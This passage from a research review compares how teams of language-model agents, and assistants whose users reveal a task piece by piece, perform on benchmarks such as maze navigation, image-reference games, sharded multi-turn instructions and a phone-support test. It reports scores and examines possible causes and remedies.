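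The same pattern holds for all four models, with and without tools. Across the eight comparisons, teams whose agents could talk scored an average of 19.5 points lower when the information was divided among them than when it was not. The usual comparison is with a single model, and there the average loss was only 3.6 points, because the benefit of discussion offset most of the loss from dividing the information. A team that matches its single-model baseline may therefore still have a serious problem with divided information.

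The benefit of discussion might be smaller against a stronger baseline. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' internal reasoning and gave the single model only one round to answer. If it had been able to check its own work, it might also have caught the seven-hour mistake.

One conversation shows how agents can exchange the right information and still misuse it. The shared supply of ingredients was split into amounts of 63, 74 and 204, and the agents were instructed to add their amounts together. The solver proposed a plan based on the total of 341, but two agents rejected it because it exceeded the amounts they could see. The leader then gave in and chose a more cautious plan.

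Some teams in *TeamGym* also beat the single model. On the enforcement cases, teams running on Gemma 3 12B succeeded 63.6% of the time with the facts divided among their members, while the model alone succeeded 27.3% of the time with all the facts. But there are only 11 enforcement cases, so the difference is four cases.

Teams are more likely to outperform a single model when that model must also read all the documents. Park and colleagues tested this as an additional condition. On commercial contracts, Gemma 3 27B scored 50.0% when it read everything itself, and its teams scored 70.0% when they divided the reading. On one of the two finance collections, GPT-5.5 scored 73.3% alone and 90.0% as a team, but on banking regulations it scored 88.9% alone and 55.6% as a team. Across the two finance collections, 18 of GPT-5.5's 60 solo runs produced no usable answer, which may account for the team's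 whole advantage in finance.

### Why the gaps cannot be averaged

The three benchmarks hold different things constant, and their single models have different jobs.

| | *TeamGym* | *Silo-Bench* | Menus and task allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | The problem and its necessary facts | The amount of data per agent | The problem and the total information |
| Single model receives | Only the necessary facts | All the raw data | All the agents' information, already merged |
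| Final answer comes from | The coordinator | Every agent | Both agents together, or the leader |
| Score | Share of problems solved | Success rate, probably the share of correct agents | Percentage of the best possible value |

Similar scores can mean different things. A 20-point loss in *TeamGym* means 20 more failures in every 100 problems. A 20-point loss on the menus could mean that every menu is a fifth worse than it should be, or that a fifth of the menus are impossible and the rest are perfect.

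The choice of baseline matters even more. GPT-5.5's teams scored 90.0% on the finance collection when they had to find the facts in documents. That is 10 points below the same model working alone with just the necessary facts, and 16.7 points above it working alone with all the documents. The first comparison reflects the difficulty of searching as well as the difficulty of working with others. The second is closer to the choice a company faces, because no one there will have already picked out the four relevant sentences.

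Averaging the results would also mix teams of two with teams of 100, and problems that GPT-5.5 had already solved with tasks that nobody had filtered this way. The cleanest way to estimate how much dividing information lowers performance is to let agents talk both when the information is divided and when it is not, as Wang and colleagues did. They have published such estimates for only four models and one type of problem.

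## Two agents who each see part of a maze, image or table

An agent can pass on a figure such as CVS's retail revenue in one sentence, but a map, a photograph or a view of a room is harder to convey because the speaker has to choose what to describe and the listener has to work out what each word refers to. Several studies since 2025 have tested pairs of agents on such material. Davidson and colleagues ran the broadest, testing 32 models from ten developers on mazes.

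### One maze in three conditions

Each maze is a 6-by-6 grid. About 30% of the cells are walls, and the shortest route takes seven to nine steps. Mazes suit this kind of test because agents can describe a position in many equally good ways, yet a program can check whether a route is correct.

Each model tried the mazes in three conditions, with 100 runs in each:

1. One model sees the whole map.
2. One model sees two copies of the map. Each copy has question marks in place of about half the cells, but together they show everything.
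3. Two copies of the model see one half-map each and talk for up to 50 turns.

The second condition keeps a model that simply can't overlay two grids from looking like a bad collaborator.

About half the models solved nearly every maze when given the whole map. Splitting the map in two caused a statistically detectable drop in performance for only about a third of them, but almost all did worse in pairs. So combining the halves was not the main difficulty for most models.

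Pairs can avoid this loss if one agent sends the other its half of the map, which is six short lines of symbols and fits in a single message. The partner then has both halves, as in the second condition, although the two still have to agree on each move. In one published conversation, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 begins by sending its half. Smaller models such as gpt-4.1-mini often did not share their maps at all and only asked about nearby cells as they went along. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling the agents that the game was timed and that they should "hurry up".

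The table shows results for pairs of identical models. The progress score gives partial credit for getting close to the goal.

| Model | Distilled | Progress score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | No | 0.99 | 97% |
| gpt-5-mini | Yes | 0.86 | 67% |
| gpt-5-nano | Yes | 0.38 | 5% |
| gemini-2.5-pro | No | 0.84 | 74% |
| gemini-2.5-flash | Yes | 0.76 | 64% |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | Yes | 0.36 | 4% |
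| claude-opus-4.1 | No | 0.85 | 72% |
| claude-sonnet-4 | No | 0.48 | 23% |
| gpt-4.1 | No | 0.55 | 23% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | Yes | 0.39 | 1% |
| grok-3 | No | 0.41 | 13% |
| grok-3-mini | Probably not | 0.90 | 82% |

The gpt-5 result is strong evidence that, at least in mazes, no basic obstacle prevents two agents from working together when each sees only part of the problem. Pairs of gpt-5 also lost very little performance on 8 by 8 and 10 by 10 grids, where the other models did much worse.

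Davidson and colleagues found that the gap was especially large for distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model. For example, there was a large drop from gpt-5 to gpt-5-nano. But distilled models are also smaller, so it is hard to tell whether distillation or size is responsible. The best evidence against size is grok-3-mini, which xAI reportedly built at its size instead of distilling it, and which did far better than the larger grok-3. However, grok-3-mini also reasons before it answers and grok-3 doesn't, which could explain the difference instead.

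The grading made a few of the scores too low. Agents running on claude-sonnet-4 sometimes split up and explored the maze separately, which the rules didn't clearly forbid but the grading software couldn't follow. These agents also had real problems, such as repeatedly asking for agreement on a move they had already made.

### Agreeing on what (1,2) means

The mix-up over coordinates described earlier happened between two grok-3 agents. They start at row 1, column 1. The first agent can see only the cell to the right, which is open, and the second can see only the cell below, which is a wall.

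The first agent reports that (1,2) is a path, meaning row 1, column 2, but doesn't say that the row comes first. It also wrongly reports that (2,1), which it can't see, is a path. The second agent reads the first number as the column, so it takes (1,2) to be the cell below the start, where its own map shows a wall. It takes (2,1) to be the cell to the right of the start, which it can't see and now has reason to think is open.

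Suppose the second agent proposes moving to (2,1) and the first accepts, but each takes (2,1) to mean a different cell. One thinks they have moved right, and the other thinks they have moved down, into what is actually a wall.

In a 6 by 6 grid, confusing row-first with column-first coordinates leaves the six cells on the diagonal unchanged and swaps the other 30. The agents are unlikely to notice the error by comparing maps. Each agent's copy hides about half the cells and the two copies together show them all, so almost the only cells visible to both agents are the start and the goal, which lie on the diagonal. A single sentence, such as "I write the row first, counting from the top left", would prevent the problem. In the opening messages that Davidson and colleagues compare, o3 defines its coordinates, states where it is and asks for the missing cells, while gpt-4.1-mini explains only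 what the map symbols mean.

Davidson and colleagues tested whether such habits matter in general by having language models label 50 conversations from each of 53 pairings. They gave each pairing a grounding score from 0 to 1, based on whether the agents confirmed the start and goal, shared their maps and merged them, and how early they merged them. The score correlated with progress through the maze at 0.69. Because better models might be good at both, the researchers also controlled for the models' strength and developer. The association remained, with the highest grounding score associated with 0.30 more progress than the lowest.

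Agents that planned more than three moves ahead also did better, but only when they had grounded their conversation. At a grounding score of zero, planning ahead did not help, presumably because the planner was guessing at half the cells.

Even agents that share a notation can disagree about what the map shows. In one conversation, gemini-2.5-flash misread its own map and then tried to "correct" gpt-4.1, which accepted the mistake. In another, gemini-2.5-flash raised a similar objection, and grok-3-mini went back over the disputed cells with it until they agreed on the right move. Being able to veto a bad move helps only if an agent does it, which may be why a strong model couldn't bring a weak partner up to its own level.

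### Which model speaks first

When the two agents run on different models, the result can depend heavily on which one opens the conversation.

| Stronger and weaker model | Stronger first | Weaker first |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and gpt-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| grok-3-mini and gpt-4.1-mini | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| claude-opus-4.1 and claude-sonnet-4 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
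| gemini-2.5-pro and gemini-2.5-flash | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The differences in the last two rows are within the margin of error, but the first three are large. Agents tend to imitate the style of the first message. When gpt-4.1-mini opened, o3 still proposed a coordinate system, but it no longer tried to establish the whole map and worked out the route a step at a time. When o3 opened, gpt-4.1-mini adopted its coordinates. (Davidson and colleagues turned this into a repair called relay inference, in which a strong model starts the conversation and a weak one takes over.)

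The opening message seems to matter more than the strength of the model that writes it. Gemini-2.5-pro tended to write short messages, which worked well enough between two copies of that model. But when it went first with gemini-2.5-flash-lite as its partner, it scored only 0.54, while the weaker gemini-2.5-flash, which wrote longer messages, scored 0.71 in the same role.

### Baskets, vans and rooms

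Speakers can identify a grid cell by its row and column, but most things people want to talk about have no such labels, so speakers have to invent descriptions. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pictures of baskets. A "director" sees 12 baskets in a set order and describes them to a "matcher", who has the same 12 plus four extras and tries to put the 12 in the director's order. The pair plays four rounds with the same baskets in a new order each time.

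People get better at this task because they settle on short names. One pair spent the first two rounds trying out descriptions of an odd-looking basket and from then on called it the "scary rodent". Human pairs rose from 80% correct in the first round to over 90% in the fourth, and used fewer words each round. Pairs of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, began at 92.2% and fell to 76.6%. They used about three times as many words as people in the first round and didn't become briefer. Sometimes the director started describing the baskets in the wrong order.

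Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed no sign of building common ground, but they had switched off its reasoning to get quick replies. In follow-up runs with reasoning set to low, medium or high, pairs scored 92%, 92% and 100% in the fourth round. These figures are rough, because each setting had only one or two runs and each misplaced basket lowered the score by 8 points. They still suggest that much of the decline came from losing track of the task, which reasoning can fix. It is less clear that reasoning produced anything like the human shorthand, since these pairs remained wordy.

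Pairs of different models mostly did worse than two copies of GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.2 as director and Claude Opus 4.5 as matcher, the pair got only 8% right in the last round, again based on one or two runs. Two copies of a model may understand each other's descriptions partly because they would describe a basket the same way, an advantage that agents from different companies lack. Human matchers also struggled with GPT-5.2 as director. Their accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 points a round, much faster than it did with two copies of the model.

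Agents can also score well despite communicating poorly. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (2025), pairs of vision-language models came close to human accuracy on a picture game but differed from people in how efficiently they talked and how they adapted their wording.

One possible cause is that models assume too readily that two speakers mean the same thing. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) used conversations in which one person guides another along a route and their maps differ slightly. One map has two parked vans and the other has one, so both people can say "the parked van" and mean different vans. Models had to judge whether the speakers currently understood an expression in the same way. When the speakers understood it differently, Qwen3-VL-8B recognized this in 68% of cases without the maps but only 52% with both maps, although the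 maps made it better at recognizing when they understood it the same way. Apparently it took a van appearing on both maps as evidence that the speakers meant the same one. The models were small and judged other people's conversations, so the result may not carry over to larger models that take part themselves.

Describing a place also requires spatial reasoning. *Communicating about Space* (Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tests two agents that see the same room from different positions and talk for up to ten rounds to answer a question about it. People answered 95% of the questions correctly, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning, answered 72%. That model was right 92% of the time about which objects appear in both views, but only 46% of the time about the direction of an object that only its partner could see. When the task was to judge whether a floor plan matched the room,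 even the best models did little better than chance.

Reasoning improved GPT-5.2's recognition of shared objects from 64% to 77% but did not help it with directions or floor plans. Sikarwar and colleagues attribute most failures to errors in geometry and in matching objects across the two views. Much of the gap between models and people may therefore have more to do with understanding space than with talking to a partner.

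### Games in which telling everything is difficult

In a maze, agents can solve most of the problem by typing out their maps. Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *MT-PINGEVAL*, wanted to make this strategy impractical. Their benchmark, from Google DeepMind, has five games for two players:

- **Chess:** Each player sees a board from the same game, and they have to decide which position came first.
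- **COVR:** Each player sees one photograph, and they answer a question about both.
- **MD3:** One player describes a photograph, and the other picks it out of six or says that it isn't there.
- **Tangram:** This works like MD3, but with four geometrical shapes.
- **Name-game:** Each player has a table of people with details such as employer and favorite musician, and they have to find the one person who is in both tables.

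In the evacuation problem, agents can succeed by stating every fact they have, without thinking about what their partners need. A hundred words can't cover everything in a photograph. If all six photographs in MD3 show birds, "a bird near water" is true but doesn't help, and only the guesser can see that. The guesser has to say what is still unclear, and the describer has to look again to answer. These games therefore test whether agents can find out which part of their private information matters.

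Some of the games are better examples than others of information that is hard to convey. The nine-person table printed in the paper contains 54 words, which would fit in one message in the version that allows the longest messages. Standard chess notation can record a whole position in about 70 characters. The photographs, the shapes and the larger tables, which have up to 25 people, are harder to convey.

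### Levels of interactivity

Eisenstein and colleagues use a game's level of interactivity to describe how much conversation it needs. Player 1 has information X₁, player 2 has X₂, and player 1 gives the final answer. Each message can have at most n tokens, and the pair succeeds if its expected score is above c.

- At level 0, player 1 can succeed with X₁ alone.
- At level 1, player 1 can succeed after one message from player 2, who has heard nothing from player 1.
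- At level 2, player 1 sends a message first and player 2 replies to it.
- Each higher level adds one more message at the start.

Suppose player 1 has to decide whether their own picture has more beads than player 2's. Player 2's picture has far too much detail to describe in full, but if player 1 asks "How many beads?", player 2 can answer "Three". The game is at level 2 because player 2 can't know what to mention until player 1 asks. It has the same structure as the manual with 1,024 entries, where asking first reduced a thousand bits to eleven.

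If players can solve a game with k messages, they can also solve it with k + 1, since they can ignore the extra one. The interesting games need at least two messages. A game's level depends on n and c, and also on the model, since a better model may find a description that makes a question unnecessary. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore use the levels to guide the design of the games and don't calculate them.

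### The same number of tokens over more turns

The main experiment gives each player 128 tokens in total and spreads them over different numbers of turns. With two turns, the first player sends one message of up to 128 tokens and the second player answers the question. With 4, 8 or 16 turns, the players alternate, and each message can have up to 64, 32 or 16 tokens, respectively.

More turns should never hurt a competent pair. With 16 turns, the first player can cut the 128-token message into eight pieces, and the second can wait for all of them before answering. The pair then does exactly as well as with two turns. If a question from the second player would help, it should do better. This makes the two-turn score a useful baseline. The model and its information stay the same, so a drop can't be due to poor eyesight or weak reasoning about the game. (Reasoning tokens don't count towards the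 limit.)

Eisenstein and colleagues ran 1,000 examples of each game with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models. In most cases, more turns did not improve results. On COVR, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score with reasoning fell from 61.5% with two turns to 58.8% with 16. That fall could be chance, since it is about 1.2 times its standard error if the runs are independent. Without reasoning, its score rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, which is unlikely to be chance. Reasoning and conversation may partly substitute for each other, since both let a model work through the question in steps.

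The evidence is clearer for the two games in which a player picks out an image. All the models got worse as the number of turns grew, mainly because they stopped too early. With 16 turns available, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four on average in MD3. At 16 tokens per turn, that is less than a quarter of the 256 tokens the two players could have used. The players' prompt stated that asking for clarification was better than guessing wrong.

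Scores in the name-game rose with more turns because players could propose more people, not because they talked well. They usually proposed one person at a time until they found a match. With nine people in a table, a player has an 11% chance of naming the right person with one proposal and a 78% chance with seven different proposals. In the 16-turn version, a simple program that proposes people at random beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning. In one successful game between Gemini 2.5 Flash players, one player happened to mention an Isabella in the second-to-last message, and the other selected her without checking all her details.

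In the chess task, a good strategy can make up for short messages. Gemini 2.5 Pro often compared the number of pieces left on each board, which can only go down as a game continues. With reasoning, it was right 91.4% of the time in the eight-turn version. None of the other models in the main experiment found this strategy, and those without reasoning mostly scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

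Newer Gemini Flash models showed similar trends. Eisenstein and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.5 Flash with a fixed limit per message, so that extra turns increased the total amount the players could say. With more turns, it improved at chess but made no consistent gains in the three games with images. These tests don't include the leading models of late 2026.

In chess, when one Gemini player suggested an answer and the other accepted it, the answer was right at least 90% of the time, more often than the same models' answers overall, so too much agreement doesn't explain the failures. The models also conveyed more content per word than people do.

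In an earlier study of a game similar to MD3, people chose the right photograph 86 to 91% of the time, using about 60 words per conversation between them. The models scored lower although they could use 256 tokens. The comparison is loose because the people spoke aloud, had no length limit and were never given a photograph without a match. But they also had to rule out 12 other photographs and were trying to finish as many rounds as they could in five minutes. They typically took about four short turns, so they probably did better by choosing useful details and questions rather than by talking for longer.

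## Assistants whose users reveal the task piece by piece

The players in these games know from the start that each holds part of the answer, but a user's request to an assistant can look complete when important details are missing. The user may supply those details over the next few messages, and the assistant has to choose between answering now and finding out more. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models in simulated conversations of this kind. The models scored far lower than when they got the same information at once, even though they had everything they needed by the last message.

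### One problem in five conditions

One of the tasks is a school arithmetic problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60? Eight melt every hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

Laban and colleagues split such instructions into pieces that they call shards. Jay's problem has five:

1. The user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight.
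2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

The first shard always gives the user's overall aim, and the rest make sense in any order. GPT-4o proposed the shards, and the researchers checked and edited them by hand. They rejected an instruction if a model's score on the reassembled shards was less than 80% of its score on the original.

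An assistant that has seen the first four shards can reasonably answer "three hours". When it learns about the melting, it has to redo the calculation from the start. If it adjusts its old answer instead, it might work out that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and that Jay can replace them in another 1.2 hours, and wrongly conclude that the answer is 4.2 hours.

The study has five conditions:

| Condition | What the assistant receives |
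|---|---|
| FULL | The original problem in one message |
| CONCAT | All the shards as a list in one message |
| SHARDED | One shard per message |
| RECAP | One shard per message, then a final message that repeats them all |
| SNOWBALL | A new shard in each message, along with all the earlier ones |

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It sees all the shards and reveals whichever one best fits the conversation, so an assistant that asks whether any snowballs melt should get the answer. Nobody tells the assistant that details are missing.

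### How much the models lost

The main experiment used 600 instructions from six kinds of task. Each model tried each instruction ten times in each of the FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED conditions, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. The table shows the published scores averaged over the models.

| Task | FULL | SHARDED | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 87.6 | 35.6 | 59% |
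| Calls to software tools | 90.0 | 50.8 | 44% |
| Summaries with citations | 21.9 | 14.0 | 36% |
| Captions for tables | 35.5 | 24.2 | 32% |
| Arithmetic | 87.1 | 60.4 | 31% |
| Python functions | 72.1 | 50.6 | 30% |

The paper's introduction reports a fall from 90% to 65%, which is hard to reconcile with these scores. On the four tasks with right or wrong answers, the plain average falls from 84 to 49. The average loss of 39% follows from the results, so it is the safer figure to quote. Laban and colleagues' 2026 ICLR conference version repeats both figures for the same 15 models. It won a best paper award at the conference, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*, the web page for the study's code.

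The researchers divided 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even when an instruction was split into only two.

However, neither model performed much worse when the user supplied a German document for translation two sentences at a time. A new sentence doesn't change the translation of the earlier ones, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

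### Best runs and worst runs

Laban and colleagues also asked whether models became less capable or less consistent in these conversations. For each instruction, they defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores, and unreliability as the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. On average, aptitude fell by 16% from FULL to SHARDED, while unreliability rose by 112%.

These measures need careful interpretation on tasks with right or wrong answers, where each run scores either 0 or 100. A model that solves a problem in eight runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so does a model that solves it in two. When a success rate falls from near 100% towards 50%, nearly all of the fall therefore appears as unreliability. The result still shows that models can usually solve the problem in some conversations, so it is worth trying again. Laban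 and colleagues suggest asking the assistant to consolidate everything it has been told, then pasting its response into a new conversation.

Making a model's choice of words less random helps much less in sharded conversations than on full instructions. At the least random setting, GPT-4o's unreliability on full instructions fell from 17.8 points to 2.8, but in sharded conversations it was still about 30, even with the simulated user at the same setting. Some randomness remains at this setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

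### Answering too soon

Models often gave a complete answer before they had all the facts. In the arithmetic and Python tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth, even though an early attempt left more chances to try again. Some of the difference could come from the problems themselves, because a model may answer early when an incomplete problem happens to look complete.

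Early guesses also seem to carry over into later answers. Across four tasks, the final attempts in sharded conversations were 20 to 300% longer than answers to the full instruction. Even the correct Python programs averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 when the model received the full instruction. Models also cited documents from the middle of the conversation less often. After eight batches of documents, 20% of the citations in their summaries were to the last batch, compared with 8% for the second and third.

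Reasoning before each reply did not prevent the drop in performance. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models in the study, lost about as much as the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, which gave them more room to add their own assumptions.

Repeating the user's information recovered part of the loss on the four tasks with right or wrong answers:

| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | SNOWBALL | RECAP |
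|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

RECAP closed 44% of the gap between SHARDED and FULL for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o. SNOWBALL closed 31% and 18%, respectively. SNOWBALL is the more realistic remedy because RECAP requires knowing which message will be the last, and nobody knows that in a real conversation.

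RECAP also provides the best evidence about the cause. Its final message contains the same facts as the CONCAT list, so the model doesn't have to recall them from earlier turns. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than with the list alone, even though it had several earlier chances to answer correctly. The main remaining difference is the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers.

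### Whether the model misreads the user

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that a provisional answer is reasonable, since users usually want help straight away and developers train models to provide it. In their view, models fail because different users can mean different things by the same words, and a model assumes the meaning an average user would intend.

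They separate understanding a request from carrying it out:

P(response | conversation) = Σ P(response | intent) × P(intent | conversation),

where the sum runs over everything the user might want. Suppose a model solves 95% of the problems it has understood, but understands only 60% of conversations correctly. If it never succeeds by luck, it gives the right answer 57% of the time. Better problem-solving could add at most three points.

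The proposed remedy is a mediator, a language model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the assistant to answer. Another model derives a few general rules for the mediator by comparing failed conversations with the corresponding full instructions, using five examples from each task.

| Model | Full instruction | Sharded | Sharded, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
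| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The paper reports 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with the full instruction, but the model's four task scores average 91.1. The mediator closed roughly 60% of the gap for each model. Mem0, a system that stores and retrieves facts about the user, raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5, so failure to retrieve the facts doesn't seem to be the main problem.

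The mediator works, but the theory behind it is less convincing. Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue that users leave out information that no model, however large, can recover from the conversation. That is true before the user mentions the melting snowballs, but by the end the conversation contains all the information needed. The mediator succeeds using only that conversation and some general rules, one of which is to take details from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. This is much like starting again with a consolidated request, so the result fits Laban and colleagues' explanation at least as well.

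Liu, Zhu and colleagues also point out that weak and strong models in the 2025 study had similar relative losses. They put these losses at about 60%, but the models actually kept about 60% of their scores and lost 34 to 50%. The similarity shows that greater capability had not solved the problem by early 2025, but it doesn't rule out that a better model could.

### Users who change their minds

Real users also correct themselves and move on to new requests. Someone who asks for a restaurant in New York may then add that they are vegan, change the location to Brooklyn, or ask the assistant to book a table. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested all three kinds of change in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*. They worked backwards from existing benchmark problems, inventing earlier messages that lead up to each one. Every conversation ends with the original problem, so they could mark the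 final answer automatically.

The table shows the percentage of problems that GPT-5.5 solved. Each kind of change happened twice, so the conversations in the last row contain six changes.

| What the user does | Arithmetic | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the whole task at once | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Adds details | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Corrects details | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
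| Changes the task | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Does all three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

When the user added details, which is the same kind of change as sharding, GPT-5.5 scored only 3 to 6 points lower on tasks other than search. The 19-point drop in search is probably real, but its size is doubtful because the model did better when the user also corrected details and changed the task, and because each figure comes from only 100 questions.

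When the user added details, GPT-5.1 lost one point on arithmetic and none on database queries, but its score on software repair fell from 72% to 50%. That score fell to 0% when the user did all three. Tack and colleagues report that the model often used up the 100 tool calls allowed per message, so the 0% partly reflects that limit.

Changing the task caused the most trouble in arithmetic and database queries. Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 after each message what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time when the user had added two details and 82% of the time when the user had changed the task twice. The length of the conversation mattered less. GPT-5.1 solved 87.0% of the arithmetic problems in conversations with four user messages, and 87.5% when the user sent three more messages that changed nothing. When the three extra messages contained new changes instead, it solved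 82.0%.

Restating the current request in full also helped after changes of task. It raised GPT-5.5's score on database queries from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached when the task was stated once. With the restatement, the model no longer had to work out what the request was, so some of the loss must come from the difficulty of acting on it amid the older messages.

### Questions that require a search

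Many assistants look up documents before they reply, so an incomplete question can also produce a bad search. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested this with 750 questions that require several linked facts. A user might first describe a programme as created by the person who voices a certain character, then add other clues later. They ran 1.5 million simulated conversations across ten models and seven search methods, and scored answers from 0 to 100 by how much their wording overlapped with the correct answer.

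Splitting the questions lowered scores by an average of 5.1 points (11.7%) when each search used everything the user had written so far, and by 7.1 points (16.3%) when it used only the latest message.

The CONCAT condition shows that the loss has a different source than in the 2025 study. Rewording the question as a list of clues alone lowered scores by an average of 5.8 points. Revealing the clues one at a time then raised scores by 0.6 points, because each message gave the system another chance to search. BM25, a method that matches keywords, lost 11.7 points to the rewording and regained 5.2 through repeated searches. HippoRAG, which first has a language model pick out the names in a question, lost only 1.4 points to the rewording but another 3.4 when the clues came gradually.

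Handa and Azad found that conversations scored 11.6 points lower than single questions even when the system had retrieved every necessary passage, so better searching would not remove the whole problem. Models apparently have trouble combining evidence that arrives at different times, and the extra searches hide this in the averages.

GPT-5.6 Luna had the study's highest scores on both full questions and conversations, but it scored 5.4 points lower on conversations. Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B, which ranked fifth on full questions, lost only 0.7 points. Repeating the earlier clues closed the gap between the two conditions completely for the search methods that extract names or keywords first, and partly for the others.

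### Whether newer models lose less

Laban's team has since retested the six original tasks with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python. The actual improvement may be smaller, because the article describes a comparison with CONCAT, while the 39% is relative to FULL. The older models lost about 36% relative to CONCAT.

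Other results from 2026 disagree about how much the problem has shrunk. In tests by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.2's arithmetic score fell from 94.5 to 69.6. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 lost only one and three points, respectively, when users in Tack and colleagues' study added details to problems from the same collection. Those users added details only twice, using phrases such as "I forgot to mention", which may have prompted the models to reconsider. Newer models can evidently handle a couple of late details in an easy problem, but they may still do badly when the details arrive in many small pieces. None of these studies includes the leading models of late 2026.

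Training can reduce the loss directly. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model for correct answers and for holding back when it doesn't know enough. The method raised performance on the sharded benchmark from 62.6% to 75.1%. Tack and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on conversations with changing requests. In fewer than 50 training steps, its score on such conversations rose from 64% to 76%, with no loss on complete problems, where its score went from 94% to 95%.

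### Helping a customer fix a phone

In all these tests the user only supplies information. A customer with a broken phone also has to carry out steps on the phone, and the support agent can't see whether they worked. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in this situation.

In one benchmark, a simulated customer might report that mobile data isn't working. The agent can look up the account and switch on roaming, but only the customer can read the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode. The agent and the customer have separate software tools, and a problem may require both sets. The benchmark combines 15 groups of simple faults into 2,285 problems and uses 114 of them. After each attempt, a program checks the state of the simulated phone, so success doesn't depend on a model judge.

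GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the phone problems, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%. In the benchmark's retail and airline tasks, where the customer can only talk, GPT-4.1 solved 74% and 56%, respectively.

To find out how much the division mattered, Barres and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o4-mini without a customer. The agent received a written summary of the problem and controlled both the phone and the account. Success was lower with a customer than without one, by 18% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini (these appear to be percentage points).

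Missing information is only part of that gap. The summary also states what counts as success, and an agent that takes the actions itself doesn't have to explain anything or rely on someone else to follow instructions. Planning was also a problem, since both models, especially o4-mini, did better when the agent received the complete list of actions but still had to guide the customer. On problems that needed more than seven actions, agents with a customer almost never succeeded, and agents with full control did badly too.

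All four models in the study date from the first half of 2025, so the results measure the gap at that time. As with Sotopia, higher scores for later models would not by themselves show that the gap has closed.

### Simulated users and real people

Language models play the user in most of these studies, and their mistakes can make an assistant look worse than it is. Laban and colleagues checked 200 sharded conversations by hand and found that simulation errors affected the validity of only about 2%, far too few to explain the drop in performance on their tasks.

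In the phone test, the simulated customer made a mistake that made success impossible in 3 of 50 conversations. If the agent would otherwise have succeeded in all three, these mistakes could explain 6 of GPT-4.1's 18 points. Simulated customers made such mistakes about twice as often in the retail and airline tasks, in 12% and 13% of conversations. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower rate in the phone test to the simulated phone, since a customer who has to check its status bar has less opportunity to make things up.

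A simulated user can also be too helpful. In the sharded conversations, the user states the overall aim first, never gives up, and eventually supplies every detail. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment in which people asked to pass on complete instructions through a chat did so only 34% of the time. They therefore expect real losses to be larger than those they measured.

But simulated users are unhelpful in other ways. Many people would give several details at once, and would object if the assistant said "three hours" without allowing for melting. The simulated user moves on to the next detail instead, and Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue that models mistake this for approval. Tack and colleagues' users mostly follow a fixed script whatever the assistant replies, so a model gains nothing by asking them a good question. It is therefore unclear whether the tests overstate or understate the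 loss with real people.

The description of the simulated user can affect the result. In the phone test, agents did better when the simulated customer was a patient 41-year-old office administrator than when it was an easily flustered 64-year-old retired librarian. When the customer had no description, agents did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

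## Talks and games in which some information should stay private

Agents can solve the evacuation problem by stating every fact they know, but this approach fails when some facts are confidential. Suppose a manager, a personnel officer and a finance officer each have an agent, and the three agents are planning layoffs. The personnel agent knows the layoff policy, and the planning can't proceed unless it shares it. It also knows that one employee is on protected leave, which it must not reveal. It has to decide what to tell each of the other agents, and they have to work out what to ask it.

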